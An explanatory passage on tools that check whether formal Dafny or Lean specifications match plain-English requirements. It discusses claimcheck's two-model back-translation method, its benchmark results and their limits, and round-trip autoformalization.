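A person can also judge the whole specification at once if it is in a language they can read. De Moura suggests that models explain formal specifications in plain language for people who can't write them. In February 2026, Midspiral, which develops tools for verified programming, released a program for this purpose called claimcheck. Its announcement, *New open tool*, distinguishes whether a model can prove its code correct from whether the proof guarantees what the user wanted. Claimcheck addresses the second question for Dafny.

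The user pairs each requirement, written in English, with the Dafny lemma (a small theorem) that is supposed to express it. One model translates the lemmas into English without seeing the requirements so that, as in LeanSide, it can't copy the user's words. A second model compares each translation with the requirement and confirms or disputes the pair.

The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs from five small applications. They had made eight of the lemmas wrong on purpose, for example by weakening a postcondition or by writing one that is always true. Socket's *claimcheck* page, which reproduces the documentation, gives the results:

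| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, translation without the requirement | 104 of 108 (96.3%, three runs) |
| One model, both steps in one prompt | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
| Claude Code, everything visible at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

A program that confirmed every pair would be right on 28 of 36, or 78%, so the Claude Code version did worse than such a program. The 96.3% may also overstate how well claimcheck catches wrong lemmas. The three runs contained 24 wrong lemmas, and the documentation doesn't state how the four errors were distributed. If all four were wrong lemmas that claimcheck confirmed, it caught 20 of the 24, or 83%. The developers credit the improvement to hiding the requirement, but the versions also differed in their models and in how many pairs they handled at a time.

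Translating a specification into English exposes errors visible in its text, such as a missing condition or a property that is true by definition. Wayne's Alloy example would probably look odd once translated: "If importing is allowed when a snapshot is signed, then a signed snapshot may be imported."

Translating a formal statement into English is less useful when the statement's meaning depends on something outside the text. In one of claimcheck's examples, the requirement is that a counter is never negative, and the lemma states that m ≥ 0 if `Inv(m)` holds. A model given only the lemma can't determine what `Inv` requires. If no value satisfies `Inv`, the lemma is vacuous, but its English translation still sounds correct. An accurate English translation of the faulty matrix exercise from the textbook study would likewise not show how Lean's library defines inverses.

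Claimcheck has a model make the comparison by default, so a shared misreading can go undetected here too. If the requirement is "remove duplicates" and the translation is "the result contains one copy of each number in the input", a model may well confirm that they match. The user who wanted [1,3,4] would object, but only if they read translations that claimcheck has confirmed. A later version, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, at least has programmers write the intended meaning in English next to the formal conditions, where a colleague can read both.

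Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also turn the English back into a formal statement. A formal tool then checks whether the two formal statements are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the translation step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The researchers tested the method on legal texts, including the Texas Transportation Code.

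Round-trip checking translates a formal statement into English and back, and uses agreement between the two formal statements as evidence that the first is faithful to the request. For "remove duplicates", that evidence could be misleading. The first formal statement might require one copy of each number, even if the user meant something else. The English version would spell out that requirement, the second formal statement would include it too, and the tool would prove the two equivalent. The round trip catches translation errors, but it starts after the request has been interpreted, so the later steps repeat any mistake in that interpretation.

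Clearer English should make the misreading easier for a person to notice. Claimcheck's benchmark doesn't measure this, because a model made the comparisons. The closest evidence comes from LeanSide, where students caught some unfaithful translations this way but tended to overlook those in steps marked as correct.
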